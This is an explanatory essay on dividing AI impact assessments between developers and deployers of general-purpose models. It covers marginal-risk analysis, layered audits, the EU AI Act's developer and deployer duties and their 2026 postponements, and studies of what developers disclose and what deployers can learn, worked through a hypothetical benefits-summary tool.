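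Researchers have mostly measured the model itself, which is the kind of measurement that sceptics distrust. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers published between 2011 and 2023. They found that 57% examined the model, while 25% examined how users interact with its output. Most of the papers are older than today's general-purpose models. AI Now wanted developers to face scrutiny but shared some of the sceptics' distrust, warning in a 2023 brief that narrow benchmarks could turn assessment into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

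The third step therefore holds for general tests of bias or reasoning when the eventual use is very different from the test, but it is much weaker when the test closely resembles the use. Developers can make tests closer to use by building them around tasks that usage data show to be common, such as answering questions about symptoms in the languages people use.

### Marginal risk as a comparison

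*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, partly answers the problem of the missing counterfactual. The paper, which concerns models whose weights anyone can download, proposes that assessors estimate a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines or closed models.

The assessor starts by naming a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails that trick people into revealing passwords. The assessor then establishes how common these emails already are and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, stop them. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that the model makes the problem worse, consider how easily people could defend against the increase, and state the assumptions and remaining uncertainty. A model that writes better fraudulent emails may add little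 risk if filters block them because of the links they contain, but it may add more if criminals can now hold long, convincing conversations with thousands of victims at once.

This allows a comparison without a list of every deployment, but only for threats that somebody has already identified. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues designed it to assess deliberate misuse, and it fits less easily where the harm comes from ordinary use. If a housing office uses a model that ranks families badly, for example, the right comparison depends on how well its staff sorted applications before.

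The baseline can also shift. If each new model raises a risk by 10% and assessors compare it only with the previous model, each increase will look modest, but five releases will raise the risk by 61%. Assessors could avoid this by also comparing the risk with its level at a fixed earlier date, though the older the baseline, the harder it is to separate the models' effect from that of other changes.

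### Assessment without accurate prediction

The conclusion that a model-level assessment cannot achieve the aims of an AIA depends on what those aims are. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) identifies two. The first is to make the people who build a system consider its social effects early, while the system is still easy to change. The second is to document their decisions and reasons, so that others can hold them to account and policymakers can learn what to regulate.

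Selbst, who later co-wrote the sceptical paper with Wang, was doubtful about the first aim in 2021. He expected the profit motive and the fear of liability to interfere with it, at least in the short term. But he argued that documentation could be useful even if companies complied only partly. In his view, assessments are most valuable when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, and when its builders have the relevant expertise but too little incentive to produce the information. He was writing before ChatGPT, about algorithmic systems in general, but the description fits the developers of general-purpose models well.

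A record of this kind can be useful even if its forecasts are wrong. A developer could write down which uses it expects, which languages and groups it has tested, which problems it has found and why it considers the model ready for release. A year later, a regulator could compare this record with usage data and reported harms. If the developer had expected few medical questions but users in India and Brazil asked many, the regulator would learn where the forecast went wrong and could require better tests for the next model. Without the record, the regulator could not tell whether the developer had missed the risk or had known about it and released the model anyway.

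Wang and colleagues' criticism of testing before release does not rule out this use of documentation. It shows only that a model-level assessment cannot predict what will happen to particular people in a particular deployment, and so cannot replace the deployer's own AIA. The model-level assessment can still cover the harms of building the model, defects that many products will inherit, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Selbst's account also shows a weakness in relying on such records, because the company being assessed holds most of the information and decides how candidly to record it.

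## Dividing the assessment between developers and deployers

If a model-level assessment cannot replace the deployer's own AIA, lawmakers can require both. The developer then assesses the model itself, including its training data and the errors that recur in every product built on it, and the deployer assesses how it uses the model. Each has to share its findings with the other. A third company often sits between them, building a product on the model and selling it.

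In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a language model, a software company uses it to build a tool that summarises benefit claimants' files, and a benefits office in an EU country buys the tool for the officers who decide claims.

| Stage | Who acts | What they know | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Developer | Training data, test results, how people used its last model | Any knowledge of this office |
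| Building the tool | Software company | Its own prompts, filters and trial runs | What the model learned from, and how this office decides claims |
| Purchase | Benefits office | Its claimants, its rules, its officers' workload | Which languages and groups the developer tested |
| Use | Officers and claimants | Officers see the summary; claimants know their own history | Whether other offices have the same problem |

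Suppose the tool omits medical details more often when claimants write in a second language. The developer could have tested for this, but had no particular reason to. The software company may have tried the tool only on fluently written files. The office would discover the fault by comparing summaries with the original files, or from a series of successful appeals. But a claimant who loses may never learn that the office used a summary.

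### Auditing in three layers

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides the work into three audits. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, its quality management and who in the organisation is accountable for what. A model audit examines the model's capabilities and limitations after initial training, before anyone adapts it. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues while people use it.

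Application audits have two parts. A functionality audit checks whether the product's intended purpose is legal and ethical and whether the product serves it. An impact audit tracks the product's effects on people over time. A functionality audit of the benefits tool could find that summarising claims is lawful and that the summaries are mostly accurate. Only an impact audit could find that second-language claimants were losing benefits they were entitled to.

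The layers are meant to inform each other. If the governance audit finds poor records of the training data, the model auditor knows to test more widely. The application auditor needs the model audit's list of limitations. The layers also overlap, since training data can come up both as a matter of company procedure and as a cause of the model's behaviour.

Mökander and colleagues answer several objections to this plan. They reject the suggestion that auditors should examine only applications, arguing, much as AI Now's group did, that the developer is best placed to manage some risks. They accept the objection that no audit can find every risk, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, collecting more photographs may make facial recognition less racially biased, but it also reduces privacy. They argue that an audit at least brings such choices into the open.

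They offer less help with a practical problem. People continually retrain open models and upload new versions, so an auditor may not know which version to examine. They answer that an insufficient audit can still complement other safeguards, which is true but doesn't help the auditor choose a version.

By design, the blueprint also leaves out who should conduct the audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on them. Settling those questions is the purpose of a forum, so the three layers provide a method of assessment but not the accountability that an AIA needs.

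### The division in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides some of that accountability. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

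Under the Act, systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

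The AI Act's duties on products depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and some decisions about access to essential services. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using them. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the specific harms they face, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. This assessment is similar to the Canadian form but has no score.

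The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The table combines these amendments with the dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation, information, copyright and training summary, for all developers of general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
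| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, for models with systemic risk | Same dates |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

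Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For now, the law requires the developer's half of the assessment but not the deployer's. The benefits office has no duty yet under Article 27, though privacy law may require it to assess its data processing, and the Omnibus will let it reuse relevant parts of that document.

The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is also unfinished. In a notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to volunteer to try the draft on one of their own systems.

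Even after December 2027, the office's duty will depend on how the software company classifies the tool. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, and a company could argue that writing a summary is preparatory. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and a company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and provide it to national authorities on request. Canada's rules cover summaries that officers rely on to determine eligibility, so the same tool could need an assessment there but not in the EU.

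If an office's staff use a general-purpose chatbot to rank claimants, the office can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with the much heavier duties of a company that builds one. The European Union now requires the chatbot's original provider to help in such cases by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and allowing access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one.

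This exception is narrower than the one AI Now's group opposed in 2023, since it removes only the duty to cooperate. But it removes that duty where an office has taken on the most responsibility and has the least information.

When a company deliberately builds a high-risk product on another developer's model, the company and the developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs. This applies even to free and open-source general-purpose models, although the developer of a downloadable model may not know that the company exists. The agreement protects the company rather than a benefits office that uses the product, which depends on what the company includes in its instructions.

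### Whether the developer's duties amount to an AIA

Unlike Facebook over Myanmar, a developer in the EU answers to an outside body. The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models, and it can demand documents, impose fines and order a developer to withdraw a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But a developer does not need permission to release a model, so the process lacks the decision point that a permit gave the authorities in Wyoming.

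The range of harms is narrower than in an AIA. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess for models with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also covers risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, but the developer must first use the Code's process to decide whether these are systemic.

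Bias in benefit summaries could easily fall outside the legal definition of systemic risk. That definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model may omit the same medical details. A developer could therefore follow the Code conscientiously without ever testing for this bias.

The Code also covers how a developer organises itself, much as a governance audit would. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These arrangements make it easier to find out who inside the company neglected a risk, but they don't give anyone outside the company a say.

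Following the Code is also weaker evidence of compliance than meeting a harmonised standard would be, because only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

The public sees little of the result. The training summary is public, but the technical documentation goes to the regulator on request. Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code mentions community consultation as one way to gather information but does not require it. AI Now's procedure, by contrast, depended on public comment and the right to challenge an agency's answers.

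The deployer's assessment comes closer to an AIA, because it names the affected groups and the harms they face, and goes to a national market surveillance authority. But Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to consult those groups either. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers, makes participation part of the method, but its advice is not binding.

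### What developers choose to report

Dividing the assessment leaves developers to decide most of what they measure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied what developers had disclosed, mostly without being legally required to. It covered 186 reports released with a model and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from outsiders.

They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. A developer can often assess these without knowing how the model will be used, so they are a fair test of the developer's share of the assessment. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

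Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues scored each release report on all seven subjects and gave a zero for any it omitted, but they searched for outside papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones from that search. A specialist paper on bias will contain more detail about bias than a general report on a new model. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation is.

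The zeros still matter because outsiders cannot fill in all the missing information. Only 12% of developers' reports mentioned the labour of labellers and moderators, and outside evaluations barely covered it, since only the company knows whom it employed and on what terms. On the other six subjects, developers' reports gave much less detail than outside evaluations, even after statistical adjustment for differences between providers and countries.

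Environmental reporting declined most clearly. Its average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Bias reporting was more erratic, at 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the next quarter. Individual companies also differed from the average. Meta's score for bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4, but its environmental score was 3 for both.

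Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, seven of them at companies or non-profits. One company employee said that evaluations happen if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said they downplayed bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Others lacked staff or reliable methods. An interviewee at a non-profit said that some computing suppliers would not reveal where their data centres were, which makes it hard to estimate emissions. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, so the interviews show some of the reasons but not how common each is.

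Developers reported environmental impacts in detail a few years ago, so a legal duty to report could bring those figures back. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, though for the regulator rather than the public. A duty to report impacts on privacy or labour would achieve less until someone develops better ways to measure them.

### What deployers can find out

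The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, consulted more than 60 companies in 2024 about how they assess AI. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports that many had trouble getting information from the developers of models they used. Some developers kept it secret for commercial reasons. Others had training datasets too large to describe well, or left the questions to sales staff who couldn't answer them. Sometimes the developer had never given the information to the company that sold the product.

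Deployers have some leverage. One company got answers by citing legal obligations in its sector and the damage secrecy could do to the supplier's reputation, and a bank said its regulators expected it to question suppliers. Several companies said suppliers had become more open in recent years. Berrick doubts that appeals to reputation always work, given how many companies still complained.

Some companies also scrutinise well-known developers less closely. This saves time, and a large developer may well test more thoroughly than a small one, but a fault in a popular model affects more people.

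Information about the model would not solve every problem. Many companies struggled to foresee the uses of a general-purpose model or to estimate how likely the harmful ones were. A common formula multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity, so if the likelihood is a guess, the result is too. Companies also used the assessments to protect themselves, for example against the loss of trade secrets, and some risk managers met resistance from leaders who wanted to go ahead anyway.

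The Forum's findings show the kinds of difficulties companies face, but Berrick gives no figures for most of these difficulties and does not consistently distinguish developers from deployers. The consultation also took place before the EU's duties on developers began, so it cannot show whether those duties have helped.

This arrangement is hardest on small deployers. A large bank can employ people to question a developer, while a small benefits office may have one employee for all its software. To help deployers, the European Commission plans to offer a standard questionnaire as an automated online tool. Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on earlier assessments of similar uses, including those made by the system's provider. Some of the companies that Berrick consulted already use one assessment for several comparable uses, though they had little guidance on what counts as comparable. Two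 benefits offices could reasonably share most of an assessment, but if only one of them has many second-language claimants, the shared part would not reveal a fault that affects those claimants.

Harms that build up across many deployments are harder to assign to anyone. In the European Union, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the products that the same company or corporate group builds on them. National authorities supervise most other products and their deployers. If fifty offices in ten countries used the same summarising tool, their assessments would go to authorities in ten countries, while the AI Office supervised the underlying model.

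Information about faults also has to reach the developer. Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer that finds a serious risk must tell the product's provider and the national authority. In the benefits case, the provider is the software company, which can change its prompts or add a check for missing medical details. If the fault lies in the model, other companies' tools built on it may have the same fault, and their customers will benefit from the finding only if the software company or an authority tells the developer.
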